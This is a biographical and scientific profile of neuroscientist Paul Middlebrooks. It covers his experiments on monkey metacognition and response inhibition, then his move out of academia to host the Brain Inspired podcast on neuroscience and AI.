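# Paul Middlebrooks: from research on metacognition in monkeys to the Brain Inspired podcast

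## His route into neuroscience and the betting task for monkeys

Paul Middlebrooks is a neuroscientist and the host of *Brain Inspired*, a podcast about neuroscience and artificial intelligence. He earned a degree in molecular biology at the University of Texas in 2001, defended his doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh in May 2011, and then spent about six years as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. He left academic science and started the podcast in 2018. By 2024 he was back in a laboratory, working in Eric Yttri's group at Carnegie Mellon University, according to his notes to episode 185. He still hosts the podcast, and in August 2026 he hosted *Alison Barth discovers how different neuron types contribute to cortical function*. Two terms come up throughout his later work. Deep learning is the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, which learn patterns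 from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Neuro-AI is research that uses AI models to study brains, or findings about brains to improve AI.

He started university in aerospace engineering but switched to molecular biology after two years because engineering wasn't what he had expected, he told the interviewer Andrea Hiott in Love & Philosophy's *Academic dissonance, unexpected paths & process*. After graduating, he worked for a few years as a laboratory technician, first in a biology lab and then in a neuroscience lab down the hall that studied how the visual cortex develops. He wanted to understand consciousness, and he thinks the book that got him interested in neuroscience may have been *Neurophilosophy*, in which the philosopher Patricia Churchland argues that people who study the mind need to know about the brain.

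He entered graduate school asking "how can I study consciousness?" and joined Marc Sommer's laboratory, which worked with monkeys. Most research on consciousness uses people, who can describe what they experience, so Middlebrooks looked for the closest question that monkeys could help answer. He told Hiott that he asked himself "what is the highest cognitive function I can study". He settled on metacognition, which means monitoring or controlling one's own mental processes, such as judging whether a decision just made was correct. This was a risky choice for a doctoral project, and in the preface to his thesis, *Neuronal correlates of metacognition in primate frontal cortex* (2011), he credits Sommer with the adage that a risky attempt is brave if it works and stupid if it doesn't.

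Middlebrooks took the framework for his thesis from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who in 1990 divided any cognitive process into two levels. The object level carries out the task, such as reading a poem, and the meta level keeps an updated model of the object level. The meta level monitors the object level through information flowing up from it, as when a reader notices that the poem made no sense. It controls the object level by sending information down, as when the reader goes back to the first line. Middlebrooks liked the scheme's simplicity but thought it explained little to a neuroscientist, because it did not specify how neurons would carry the information in either direction. To find out, he needed an animal that monitored its own decisions and a task that revealed this monitoring.

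### Why a bet

Researchers had mostly tested animals for metacognition with opt-out tasks, in which the animal can take or decline a test of varying difficulty. A correct answer earns a large reward, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining earns a small, certain reward. An animal that tracks its own uncertainty should decline hard tests more often than easy ones, and should score better when it can decline than when it must take the test. Rats, dolphins, macaques and orangutans had all met these criteria.

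Middlebrooks saw several problems with letting the animal decline a test. The animal may treat "decline" as just another answer, the right one for difficult-looking stimuli. In many versions the decline button appears next to the test, so the animal can keep looking at the stimulus and doesn't need to consult anything internal. Other researchers had shown that simple reinforcement-learning models, which repeat whatever was rewarded before, reproduce opt-out behaviour without monitoring uncertainty. On a declined trial the animal makes no decision, so a researcher has nothing to compare its judgement with.

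On every trial of a betting task, the animal makes a decision (object level) and then wagers on whether it was correct (meta level). Monkeys had done such tasks before, including the token version described by Ferrigno et al. (2019). In that version, a high bet wins or loses three tokens, a low bet always wins one, and the monkey gets food when its "bank" of tokens is full enough. Monkeys tended to bet high more often after correct answers. But they answered with their hands, which they could see and feel, and they had to keep count of tokens from one trial to the next. Middlebrooks and Sommer wanted a task that involved as little as possible beyond a decision and a bet.

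### One trial

The monkey sits facing a screen in a dimly lit room, with its head held still, and gives all its responses by saccade, a rapid eye movement. It first looks at a central spot for 500 to 800 milliseconds. A dim target then appears in one of four places, before masks appear in all four and hide it. The time between target and masks, called the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), is 16.7, 33.3, 50 or 66.7 milliseconds. A shorter SOA makes the target harder to find. The monkey must keep looking at the centre for another 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, until the spot goes out, and then has a second to move its eyes to where it thinks the target was.

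It gets no reward at this point and no sign of whether it was right. A new central spot appears, the monkey looks at it, and after a further 500 to 800 milliseconds a red and a green target come up. One means a high bet and the other a low bet, with the colours reversed between the two animals. The bet targets swap places at random, so the monkey cannot prepare the second eye movement while it makes the first. Only after the bet does it get any juice:

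| | High bet | Low bet |
|---|---|---|
| Decision correct | 5 drops | 3 drops |
| Decision incorrect | 0 drops and a 5-second time-out | 2 drops |

Suppose the monkey's chance of being correct is *p*. A high bet earns 5*p* drops on average. A low bet earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + *p*. The high bet is therefore better when 5*p* > 2 + *p*, meaning when *p* is above one half. (This ignores the time-out, which makes a wrong high bet somewhat worse and pushes the threshold up a little.)

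At the shortest SOA, the monkeys were right about 30% of the time. The best fixed bet at that level is low, which earns 2.3 drops a trial, while a monkey that always knows whether it was right, and bets accordingly, earns 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9 drops. At the longest SOA, they were right about 70% of the time, and the best fixed bet is high, which earns 3.5 drops, against 4.1 for perfect self-monitoring. Perfect self-monitoring therefore adds 0.6 of a drop per trial in both cases, a real but modest incentive. A monkey could earn most of the available juice by noticing only how hard the trial was, so the amount it earned is weak evidence of metacognition. The case for metacognition depends instead on how closely its bets matched its decisions from trial to trial.

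### What the two monkeys did

*Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task* (Middlebrooks and Sommer, 2011), which is also the second chapter of the thesis, reported results for two rhesus monkeys, N and S. Once trained, N completed 8,735 trials over 49 sessions and S completed 11,201 over 55. As the SOA grew, both monkeys made more correct decisions and bet high more often, from about 35% of trials at the shortest SOA to about 60% at the longest.

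A monkey that ignored its own decisions and bet high whenever the masks came late would produce the same averages. So Middlebrooks and Sommer looked at each SOA separately, where the timing of the display is identical on every trial and can't guide the bet. Monkey N was correct on 32% of its 2,207 trials at the shortest SOA. It bet high after 72% of its correct decisions and 22% of its incorrect ones.

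They measured the strength of this link with the phi correlation, which runs from 0 (random betting) to 1 (perfect association between bets and decisions). Phi is the square root of chi-square divided by the number of trials, so for the trials just described it was √(439 / 2,207), or .45. Over all trials, phi was .48 for N and .74 for S. Some of that correlation could come from difficulty, because these figures mix easy and hard trials, but the averages within single SOAs were only slightly lower, at .45 and .70. The link was still present when the researchers later recorded from neurons. *Neuronal Correlates of Metacognition in Primate Frontal Cortex* (Middlebrooks and Sommer, 2012) reports an average phi of .45 over 150 sessions with N and .57 over 182 sessions with S.

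Reaction time was another possible cue. People tend to answer faster when they are confident, and both monkeys made correct decisions faster than incorrect ones, by about 18 milliseconds for N and 11 for S. A monkey might have learned to bet high after a quick saccade. If it had, correct decisions that preceded high bets should have been faster than correct decisions that preceded low bets. The gap was only 4 to 5 milliseconds in each animal and was not statistically significant. The same comparison for incorrect decisions also found no significant difference. (The thesis does list one odd value there, 280.4 milliseconds for N's incorrect decisions with high bets. That is hard to square with N's average of 236.7 for all incorrect decisions, and looks like a misprint for 240.4.)

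As a further check, Middlebrooks and Sommer used signal detection theory, a standard way of measuring how well someone tells signal from noise. They treated a correct decision as the signal and a high bet as the report of it, so *d*′ measured the distance, in standard-deviation units, between the rate of high bets after correct decisions and the rate after incorrect ones. It stayed flat as SOA increased, between 1.33 and 1.40 for N and between 2.3 and 2.4 for S. If the monkeys had been betting on what they had seen of the target, *d*′ should have risen, since a longer SOA gave them a longer look.

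The researchers first trained the monkeys on the two stages separately, and in the bet-only sessions the computer assigned "correct" and "incorrect" at random to decide the payoff. They then followed S for 33 days on the full task. Until about day 13 its bets were unrelated to its decisions, and it bet high roughly 55% of the time regardless. Phi then climbed and levelled off around day 23. Middlebrooks gives two inconsistent sets of phi values for the periods before, during and after this change: .027, .28 and .68 in the running text of the thesis, but .01, .53 and .70 in a figure caption. In both sets S began at chance and ended close to .7, which fits the ten-session switch from random to decision-based betting in the published abstract, but the discrepancy leaves it unclear how well S was betting midway.

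### Whether the betting shows metacognition

Under Middlebrooks and Sommer's operational definition, a monkey displays metacognition if its bets track its decisions. Critics of this kind of animal research think this standard is too loose. Over weeks of juice rewards, an animal could learn to link one cue with the red target and another with the green one. The cues must correlate with being right or wrong, but they don't have to represent the animal's own decision. On this view, the monkey has learned an ordinary association that happens to involve a cue inside its head.

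The experiment controls well for external cues, because the display was the same within each SOA, the task did not involve the monkey's hands, and there was no feedback before the bet. Internal cues are much harder to exclude. For example, the monkey might sometimes fail to see the target, guess, and bet low because it has learned to do so after guessing. Middlebrooks thinks this is unlikely, partly because a monkey that saw nothing could more simply abandon the trial and start another. But the researchers did not count the trials that monkeys abandoned before deciding, which weakens his argument. They did count refusals to bet, which were rare but more common on hard trials, and took them as further evidence of metacognition. This interpretation seems generous, because refusing to bet brought a 10-second time-out and no juice, so an unsure monkey should have bet low.

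N's results at the shortest SOA are better evidence against the guessing explanation. If N either saw the target and bet high, or guessed blindly among four places and bet low, its 32% accuracy would mean that it saw the target on only about 9% of trials, yet it bet high on 38%. Blind guesses should also be right 25% of the time, but N was right on only about 15% of the trials where it bet low. Doing worse than chance requires information, so N's bets apparently drew on something that its first eye movement had not used, much as a person may notice a slip a moment after making it. However, the computer scored any saccade that landed outside the target's window as incorrect, so some of these errors may have been stray eye movements that the monkey recognized as such.

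Later studies tested metacognition in monkeys in other ways. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex in macaques, and found that this region supports metacognition independently of how well the animals perform the task. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* adds that the monkeys in that study relied on reaction time as a cue only when the pulses disrupted the region. It also cites evidence that monkeys can transfer an escape response to new tasks, which is hard to explain if they have only learned to link the response to particular stimuli. Middlebrooks and Sommer did not test for such transfer. They also offered their monkeys only two sizes of bet, whereas the experiments in *Strategic and Graduated, Retrospective and Prospective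 Metacognitive Judgments by Monkeys* let the animals stake a small, medium or large number of tokens.

Another approach is to give the monkeys' task to people. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* sets out the reasoning: if humans can solve this type of betting task without metacognition, monkeys might be doing so too.

Even if the betting is metacognition, it may not be conscious. Years later, Middlebrooks told Hiott that on some trials the monkey "seemed to be aware of what it was doing", though he called this a very rough summary of the thesis. He was more careful in the thesis itself, where he allowed that the monitoring may be entirely implicit, as in blindsight, where an animal responds correctly to things in a blind part of its visual field. He also suggested there that any animal able to make decisions may keep an internal record of them, much as moving animals send their own brains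 a copy of each movement command.

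## What the neuron recordings found, at Pittsburgh and Vanderbilt

Once the two monkeys could bet on their own decisions, Middlebrooks and Sommer searched three areas of the frontal cortex for neurons whose activity linked the decision to the bet. The frontal eye field (FEF) helps select visual targets and produce saccades. The prefrontal cortex (PFC), which here means a dorsolateral part just in front of the FEF, is linked to working memory and rules. The supplementary eye field (SEF) lies near the midline, and other researchers had found neurons there that responded to errors, conflict and reward.

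In 1999, Kirk Thompson and Jeffrey Schall showed that the early responses of FEF neurons to a masked target predict whether the monkey will find it. Their experiment inspired the decision part of the betting task. Middlebrooks and Sommer therefore expected the FEF to encode only the decision, and the PFC and SEF to link the decision to the bet.

### How the recordings worked

Single-neuron recording measures the electrical impulses, or spikes, of one nerve cell. The researchers first operated on each monkey to attach a socket that holds the head still, chambers that give access to the brain, and coils that track the eyes. In each session they lowered a fine tungsten electrode through a guide tube until it picked up one neuron's spikes clearly enough to tell them apart from those of its neighbours. The electrode's tip stays outside the cell. The monkey then did the task while a computer logged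 the spikes. A neuron's firing varies a lot from trial to trial, so the researchers compared average rates over many trials of each kind.

They checked the electrode's location by passing a weak current through it. In the FEF, less than 50 microamps makes the eyes jump, while the SEF usually needs 50 to 100. They also had the monkey make simple saccades in eight directions to find the part of the visual field that the neuron responded to, and put one of the four targets there when they could. They studied every neuron they came across instead of selecting promising ones, so selection didn't skew the proportions they report. They recorded 87 neurons in the FEF, 112 in the PFC and 133 in the SEF.

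### The same decision with different bets

Neurons in the frontal eye field (FEF), prefrontal cortex (PFC), and supplementary eye field (SEF) all reflected the decision. Between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the target appeared, the average FEF neuron fired 26.8 spikes per second on trials the monkey went on to get right and 23.8 on trials it got wrong. The difference was similar in the PFC and smaller in the SEF. After the saccade, only SEF activity still differed between correct and incorrect decisions.

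This is not yet evidence of metacognition, because the monkeys bet high after 71% of correct decisions and low after 80% of incorrect ones, so a neuron that encoded only the decision would also seem to predict the bet. Middlebrooks and Sommer therefore held the decision constant. They compared trials in which the monkey decided correctly and bet high ("correct-high") with trials in which it decided correctly but bet low ("correct-low"). The target and the first eye movement matched across the two groups, and only the bet differed. The critical period was between the decision and the bet, measured as the 400 milliseconds around the moment when the monkey looked back at the centre of the screen. The bet targets had not yet appeared, so the monkey could not be planning a particular second eye movement.

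| Area | Neurons recorded | Neurons whose firing differed | Expected by chance | Average rate, correct-high | Average rate, correct-low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEF | 87 | 0 | about 4 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| PFC | 112 | 4 | about 5 | 21.9 | 22.0 |
| SEF | 133 | 20 | about 6 | 23.6 | 21.3 |

The prediction held for the FEF and SEF but not for the PFC. The monkeys bet about equally well whichever area was being recorded, so worse betting doesn't explain the negative results.

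Of the 20 SEF neurons, 14 fired more before high bets and 6 fired more before low bets. Some differences were large, with one neuron firing 2.5 times as much on correct-high trials, but the average difference was only 2.3 spikes per second, or slightly less than one extra spike per neuron over the 400 milliseconds. In a commentary published alongside the paper, Kentaro Miyamoto, Toshiyuki Hirabayashi and Yasushi Miyashita (2012) cautioned that it was unclear how other brain areas would read out such a signal, or how much it affects behaviour.

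In an analysis that included targets on both sides of the screen, 22 of monkey S's 72 SEF neurons distinguished the bets, but only 6 of monkey N's 61 did, when about 3 would do so by chance. The average difference in firing rate between bets was 3.5 spikes per second in S and 1.0 in N. This difference was statistically significant in each animal, so it doesn't depend on S alone, but the evidence for individual "metacognitive" neurons comes mostly from S. Monkey S also bet better, as one would expect if the signal guides bets, although two monkeys are too few to establish a relationship.

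Across the whole SEF population, activity on correct-high and correct-low trials separated roughly 200 milliseconds after the target appeared, and the difference was clearly significant by the last 200 milliseconds before the cue to move. Middlebrooks and Sommer concluded that the brain monitors a decision almost as it makes it. They also found that 15 of the 20 neurons carried a decision signal, and suggested that in the SEF this signal outlasts the saccade and so becomes available for the bet. The early difference does not seem to reflect only how well the monkey saw the target, because the neurons' firing should then have changed with the time between target and masks, and it did not.

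The recordings show less clearly what happened to the signal when the monkey used it to bet. The difference in the neurons' average activity disappeared when the bet targets came up and returned only after the bet. The 14 neurons that fired more for high bets kept their signal throughout, and Middlebrooks and Sommer think the other 6 may have briefly cancelled it out in the average.

They ran the same comparison on incorrect decisions, which was harder because many neurons had few trials. An incorrect saccade could go to any of three wrong places, and only 10% of all trials were incorrect decisions followed by high bets. The SEF population again fired more before high bets (21.4 spikes per second, against 19.6 before low bets), and the other two areas again showed no difference during the period between decision and bet. SEF firing was therefore higher before high bets whether or not the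 monkey was right. If it had indicated whether a bet was *appropriate*, it would have been higher before low bets after mistakes.

### Self-monitoring or expected reward

That pattern invites another explanation. Many SEF neurons fire in anticipation of reward, and a monkey that is about to bet high presumably expects more to drink. Middlebrooks and Sommer argued that if this were all, firing should be equal on all trials with the same bet. These are the average SEF rates in the gap before the bet, in spikes per second:

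| | High bet | Low bet |
|---|---|---|
| Decision correct | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Decision incorrect | 21.4 | 19.6 |

Within each column, the rates differed by about two spikes per second, and both differences were significant. Incorrect-high trials earned nothing and correct-low trials earned three drops, but their rates were about the same, so the neurons' firing did not track the upcoming reward either.

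The argument works only if the monkey expected the same reward every time it made the same bet, which seems unlikely. Under the task's payoffs, a monkey that is 90% sure it was right should expect 4.5 drops from a high bet, and one that is 60% sure should expect 3. Among high bets, the monkey was probably more confident on average when its decision was correct, so neurons that tracked expected reward would also fire more on correct trials than on incorrect ones. The same reasoning applies to low bets, which pay an extra drop after a correct decision. Miyamoto, Hirabayashi and Miyashita called the comparison a good control but suspected that the relationship between bets and expected reward was more complicated than the comparison assumes.

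Middlebrooks and Sommer conceded that they had not varied expected reward independently of the bet, and that they could not tell whether the same SEF neurons carry both signals. They proposed experiments that would manipulate reward and monitoring separately. Even on the reward account, the monkey must have been monitoring something, because nothing on the screen showed whether it had been right. The question is whether SEF neurons take part in the monitoring or only reflect its result, as an expected reward.

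The negative result in the PFC is less conclusive because the researchers sampled only the back third of this large and varied region. They acknowledged that they may have missed areas that matter for metacognition, or neurons that are important but rare. Recordings in any area show only which activity accompanies a bet, so a researcher has to interfere with that activity to learn whether the monkey needs it.

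### What later experiments found

Later experiments that disrupted the frontal cortex point to a larger role for the PFC than the 2012 recordings did. In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (2017), Miyamoto, Miyashita and colleagues had macaques bet on whether they had remembered a picture correctly. Temporarily inactivating one prefrontal site impaired bets about older memories, while inactivating a site in area 6 impaired bets about recent ones. Neither affected the memories themselves. Area 6 is the premotor region that contains the SEF, so the second result is loosely consistent with Middlebrooks and Sommer's finding, although area 6 is much larger than the SEF and the task tested memory. In other macaques, permanent damage to the upper dorsolateral PFC impaired judgements about memory, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal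 lobe, did not. The magnetic-pulse experiment in the previous section also implicated the PFC.

Sommer returned to the SEF with Zachary Abzug in *Neuronal Correlates of Serial Decision-Making in the Supplementary Eye Field* (2018). Their monkeys chose a rule and had to apply it later in the same trial. SEF activity linked the two decisions, but the signal for the rule appeared shortly before the monkey needed it instead of persisting between them. This supports the general idea that the SEF connects one decision to the next, but suggests that it can do so without a continuous signal like the one in the betting task. None of these experiments tested the 2012 claim directly, which would require silencing the SEF while a monkey bet on a perceptual decision.

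The recordings also don't show whether the monkeys were aware of anything, since a signal that predicts the bet could exist with or without awareness. Middlebrooks and Sommer took what they called a conservative view, that self-monitoring does not require self-awareness. The summary Middlebrooks later gave Hiott, which he called "very dirty", goes further than the paper.

### Stopping a decision at Vanderbilt

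At Vanderbilt, Middlebrooks worked with Schall on a different form of control, cancelling a planned movement at the last moment. They combined a countermanding (stop-signal) task, in which a signal to cancel the movement sometimes appears, with a perceptual decision. In the version they used for recordings, the monkey sees a checkerboard of cyan and magenta squares and looks at one of two targets to report which colour is more common. A more even mix makes the choice harder. On roughly a third of trials, a spot reappears at the centre of the screen shortly after the checkerboard as the stop signal, and the monkey earns its reward by keeping its eyes there.

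The standard explanation of stopping is a race model, which Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed in 1984. A GO process starts when the checkerboard appears, a STOP process starts when the stop signal appears, and whichever finishes first determines what the monkey does. To use invented numbers, if the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the checkerboard and STOP takes 80 milliseconds, STOP finishes at 280 milliseconds. The monkey cancels the saccade if GO would have taken 350 milliseconds, but not if GO takes 250. If the signal comes at 260 milliseconds instead, STOP finishes at 340, and the monkey cancels fewer saccades.

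A successful stop produces no movement to time, so researchers have to calculate how long STOP takes. If the monkey in this example fails to stop on 40% of trials when the signal comes at 200 milliseconds, they find the time by which 40% of saccades have begun on trials without a stop signal. If that time is 280 milliseconds, STOP took 80 milliseconds, which is called the stop-signal reaction time.

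Choosing has its own standard explanation, evidence accumulation, in which a noisy signal favouring one option builds up until it reaches a threshold. It was unclear how the two explanations fit together. Middlebrooks and Schall (2013), in *Response inhibition during perceptual decision making in humans and macaques*, which appeared in print in 2014, gave a combined task to macaques and to four people. Harder choices made both species slower and less accurate. Later stop signals led to more failures, and the saccades that escaped were faster than those on trials without a signal, as the race model predicts. But the duration of STOP did not change with the difficulty of the choice. Middlebrooks and Schall took this to mean that choosing and stopping work independently, possibly through separate mechanisms. (The measure is a blunt one. In stop-signal tasks with hand responses, basic visual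 and motor delays account for about two-thirds of it, and there is little reason for those to vary with difficulty.)

### Neurons that choose and stop

The neural study, *Countermanding Perceptual Decision-Making* (Middlebrooks, Zandbelt and colleagues, 2020), reached a different conclusion. The researchers recorded from the FEF of two male bonnet macaques, Br and Jo, over 100 sessions, and tested a third monkey's behaviour without recordings. Of 1,398 recorded units, 696 changed their firing during the task, and the analysis covers the 206 of those that ramped up before a saccade.

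The researchers tested each unit for two properties. A unit that accumulates evidence should ramp up faster when the colour is more obvious, and 107 units did this. On average, these units reached the same level just before the eyes moved, however hard the choice was. A unit involved in stopping should fall silent, or nearly so, when the monkey cancels a saccade, and it must do so before the stop-signal reaction time ends, because a later change could not have stopped the eye movement. This second test was met by 120 units. Both properties were present in 87 units, or 81% of those that tracked difficulty. If the two properties were unrelated, about 62 units would have both by chance.

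Middlebrooks and colleagues concluded that single neurons in the frontal cortex both accumulate evidence and reflect control over the response. A few details weaken the numbers. Jo supplied 77 of the 87 units. When an electrode drifted, the researchers pooled all the neurons on that channel, so some "units" are several cells and could combine one neuron that tracks difficulty with another that reflects stopping. They report that well-isolated neurons gave the same results, and show an example from each monkey. The timing test was also loose, because they counted a unit if its firing changed within 40 milliseconds of the stop-signal reaction time, which averaged only about 45 to 95 milliseconds in these animals.

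They then built a model with two GO accumulators, one for each colour, and a STOP accumulator. In the version that fitted best, the activity of each GO accumulator changes from moment to moment like this:

change in GO = evidence for its colour − inhibition from the other GO − inhibition from STOP − leak + noise

The first GO accumulator to reach its threshold determines the choice, unless STOP shuts both down first. The model reproduced the monkeys' choices, reaction times and stopping, and its GO activity collapsed at about the same times as the activity of the real neurons. It is less informative about how the two options compete, because versions with and without inhibition between the GO accumulators fitted almost equally well. In the best fit for monkey Br, that inhibition was practically zero.

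The model explains how stopping can look independent of choosing even though the same neurons reflect both. STOP has no effect on the GO accumulators for most of its duration, then inhibits them very strongly. Until then, STOP and GO run separately, so a harder choice does not lengthen STOP, which fits the earlier behavioural result.

Middlebrooks and colleagues described deciding and stopping as a single process that researchers had been testing in different ways, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The neurons they studied are close to the motor output, and any signal that cancels a saccade must eventually silence them, so their activity may show only where choosing and stopping meet. STOP is still a separate accumulator in the model, and the researchers wrote that interrupting a choice differs from making one. However, they pointed out that the overlap was not inevitable, since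 neurons in a parietal area that also tracks decisions do not seem to change early enough to help cancel a saccade. As in the betting study, they recorded activity without interfering with it, and they suggested inactivating the FEF to see whether this impairs both choosing and stopping.

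## Leaving academia and building Brain Inspired

By his fourth or fifth year as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt, Middlebrooks was frustrated. He explained why most fully in 2024, looking back about six years after leaving, when he spoke to Hiott on Love & Philosophy. He told her that his skills "were getting deeper and deeper, but narrower and narrower". He knew how to record from neurons in monkeys making decisions and how to analyse the animals' behaviour. But he likes to dip into many areas, and he was no longer very excited about his own.

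Middlebrooks couldn't remain a postdoc forever. He could look for another postdoctoral post, apply for faculty jobs, or leave academia. He felt "terribly unconfident" about running a laboratory, and on some level incompetent to do it. The new faculty members he saw were working for tenure and seemed to be "always running down the hall sweating" and never happy. He also found research on monkeys mentally tough, and it involved a lot of animal care and many procedural hurdles. But he expected that leaving would be hard to reverse, because universities want a steady run of publications.

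He told Hiott that he doesn't care about being remembered for his science, and that people who do care are more willing to compete for a career in it. He immediately added that he was probably being dishonest on some level and just telling himself that story.

Middlebrooks left academia without another job to go to. He and his wife sold their house, moved into a motorhome and tried to make a living from online businesses, starting with hers. He called this "a half plan". The podcast was his part of it, and he hoped it would eventually provide a livable income.

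### How the podcast began

Towards the end of Middlebrooks's time at Vanderbilt, more and more neuroscientists were using deep learning to model the brain. Some of the best-known early work, by Dan Yamins and others, used convolutional neural networks, which process an image in a series of layers. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects and compared its layers with the stages of the visual system that monkeys and people use to do the same. Activity in the layers resembled activity in successive stages of the brain closely enough to predict how neurons there would respond to an image. This work helped draw Middlebrooks to the subject, as he explained in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* (Middlebrooks, 2025). Yamins was the guest on episode 7 of the podcast.

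At the time, Middlebrooks knew deep learning only superficially. He searched for a podcast on the overlap between neuroscience and AI, found none, and decided to make the one he would want to hear. He released a four-minute introduction on 23 July 2018 and the first interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 001 Steven Potter* (2018), on 2 August. He had found Potter, who grew networks of living neurons in dishes, through a book chapter called "What Can AI Get from Neuroscience?" That was close to the question behind the podcast, so Potter seemed a good first guest, and he was generous with his time.

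Middlebrooks names Ginger Campbell's podcast *Brain Science* as a major early influence. He admired how well she explained things and how she asked her guests to clarify what they meant. But he wanted to go deeper into topics than popular science podcasts did, which meant not stopping to explain every basic assumption. He knew this would put off many potential listeners, and he describes *Brain Inspired* as "not produced for a general audience".

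The Brain Inspired website addresses neuroscientists, people who work in AI, and anyone else who is curious. Campbell interviewed Middlebrooks in March 2019, and in her notes to Brain Science Podcast's *Neuroscience and AI with Paul Middlebrooks (BS 155)* she praised him for making AI more accessible to people interested in neuroscience. She pointed out that each field has its own jargon and that few people are competent in both. A neuroscientist or an AI researcher can therefore be a beginner for half of an episode. Hiott found the podcast when she was studying neuroscience and needed to learn about machine learning, and she calls it almost a better teacher than some of her classes.

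### Format and range

Most episodes are long conversations with one researcher. The interview with Potter lasted 42 minutes, but episodes have since become much longer. The 250th, in which Nima Dehghani discusses how brains compute, runs for an hour and 47 minutes. Middlebrooks released it on 18 November 2026, and another episode had followed by early December. On average, numbered episodes came out about every ten days up to the 100th and have come out about every two weeks since.

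For the 100th episode, in March 2021, he made a special series. His paying supporters helped him write questions for previous guests, and he gathered the answers into short episodes, one per question. Brain Inspired's *BI 100.1 Special* (2021) opened the series by asking what new belief, behaviour or habit had most improved the guests' careers or well-being. The fourth part, Brain Inspired's *BI 100.4 Special* (2021), asked which ideas, assumptions or terms were holding back neuroscience and AI. Potter was among those who answered.

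He did nothing comparable for the 200th episode because he no longer had the time. In *Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco discuss the future of NeuroAI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he seems to remember the milestone partway through his introduction. The episode brought back the Chopin piece that had once opened the show. Monaco had scolded him for dropping it, then played the piece himself and sent in the recording.

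The range of subjects has widened a good deal. Middlebrooks first planned to cover only the overlap between neuroscience and AI, but some episodes now don't mention AI at all. In January 2026 Middlebrooks talked to the neuroscientist Michael Shadlen about how thoughts become conscious. In the autumn, according to The Transmitter's *Podcasts*, he released an episode on Neuro-AI and the sleeping brain, then one on what the philosopher Hegel has in common with a modern school that puts agency first in explaining minds, and then one on control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. Hiott herself was the guest on episode 248. The original subject is still there, but it now competes with more general questions about what kind of thing a brain is. (His own opinions on that changed over the same years.)

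### How he questions guests

Middlebrooks asks some blunt questions. In *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Middlebrooks, 2024), released on 11 September 2024, he interviews Stachenfeld, a scientist at both Google DeepMind and Columbia University. He began by saying that DeepMind had set out to use knowledge of the brain to build better AI, and that the field now mostly made its models bigger. He then asked whether it was fair to say that DeepMind had failed.

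Stachenfeld, who still worked at DeepMind, laughed and said "I guess", then disagreed with the question's simplified account of the company's history. She said the company had aimed to solve intelligence and had considered neuroscience only one of several promising routes. When Middlebrooks remarked that she was describing its neuroscientists' work in the past tense, she agreed that they had largely moved on to other work. She explained that researchers had shown that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which made these the safest investment for a company.

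He then asked Stachenfeld again whether AI had harmed neuroscience in any way. Nobody had answered directly when he put the question to a conference panel that included her. This time she described a worry about her own work. Researchers who model the brain with an artificial network leave out most of the biology because they assume it doesn't affect the conclusion. If that assumption is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too.

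At other times he gets an explanation by showing what he doesn't know. In the episode with Aran Nayebi, who builds AI systems modelled on brains, he said he would describe Nayebi's plans "incorrectly on purpose" so that Nayebi could correct him. Nayebi said the description was essentially right and then explained the motivation. Later that year, in *Chris Rozell explains how brain stimulation and AI are helping to treat mental disorders* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he stopped Rozell to ask what it meant to assess depression "subjectively". He also admitted he hadn't known that doctors had been trying for more than 20 years to treat depression with deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes. He told Hiott that he is comfortable saying he has no idea what a guest is talking about, partly because it shows listeners that it's okay not to know.

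He also carries a question from one guest to the next. In spring 2026 he interviewed Juan Gallego about a "manifesto" for neural manifolds, the relatively simple patterns that the combined activity of many neurons tends to follow. Two episodes later he spoke to Liset de la Prida, and Middlebrooks wrote in his notes that her work on manifolds was what had drawn him to invite her. He did something similar that autumn. Dehghani's episode set out how computation can arise in a physical system such as a brain, and in the next one Middlebrooks had two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate whether brains compute at all, under the title *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?*

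Middlebrooks told Hiott that early listeners complained he wasn't tough enough on his guests. He said he mainly wants to highlight their work and doesn't want to create a "gotcha moment".

The complaint is partly fair, although the problem is more how he responds to answers than what he asks. In the 200th episode, for example, he interviewed Hwang and Monaco, who both worked on the BRAIN Initiative, a large American programme that funds brain research, and had just organised a workshop on NeuroAI for it. Middlebrooks told them that graduate students were rolling their eyes at the term. "If you want funding for anything, you just call it NeuroAI," he said, and he worried that many grant applications would use the word without defining it. Monaco answered that funders can't control what applicants write but do have reviewers to pick out hype. Hwang said that projects which merely added the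 label would be easy to filter out.

Middlebrooks said "Perhaps so". Yet shortly before, Hwang had told him that when she created a funding programme at the National Science Foundation, her superiors insisted on adding "AI" to its name because AI was fashionable. This was evidence that funders reward the label too, and a tougher interviewer would have challenged her with it. But she had volunteered the story in a friendly conversation, and might not have told it in a hostile one.

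### Paying for it

The podcast did not provide the living he had hoped for. He says it grew slowly and steadily, which he attributes to the technical level of the conversations. After about a year and a half on the road, the family settled in Durango, Colorado, where money became so tight that he began to look for a job. The need for money was one of the reasons he went back to research. He came to value the podcast most for the gratitude of listeners and the friends and acquaintances he made among the guests, neither of which he had anticipated.

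Listeners can support the show with regular payments through Patreon. In return they get full episodes, the full archive, access to a Discord community and sometimes a live video chat with Middlebrooks. A substantial part of the archive appears to be restricted, since the directory radio.de listed only 165 episodes when the 250th came out.

The other source of support is The Transmitter, an online publication for neuroscientists that launched in November 2023. The Simons Foundation, which funds scientific research, pays for it but leaves it editorially independent. The partnership began on 11 September 2024, and the Simons Foundation's *The Transmitter Partners With World Wide Neuro and Brain Inspired* (2024) sets out the terms. The Transmitter promotes the podcast on its website and in its newsletter, and the podcast highlights selected Transmitter articles. Middlebrooks also became a contributor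 and agreed to work on new projects. World Wide Neuro, which lists and archives neuroscience seminars, joined on the same day on the same promotional terms.

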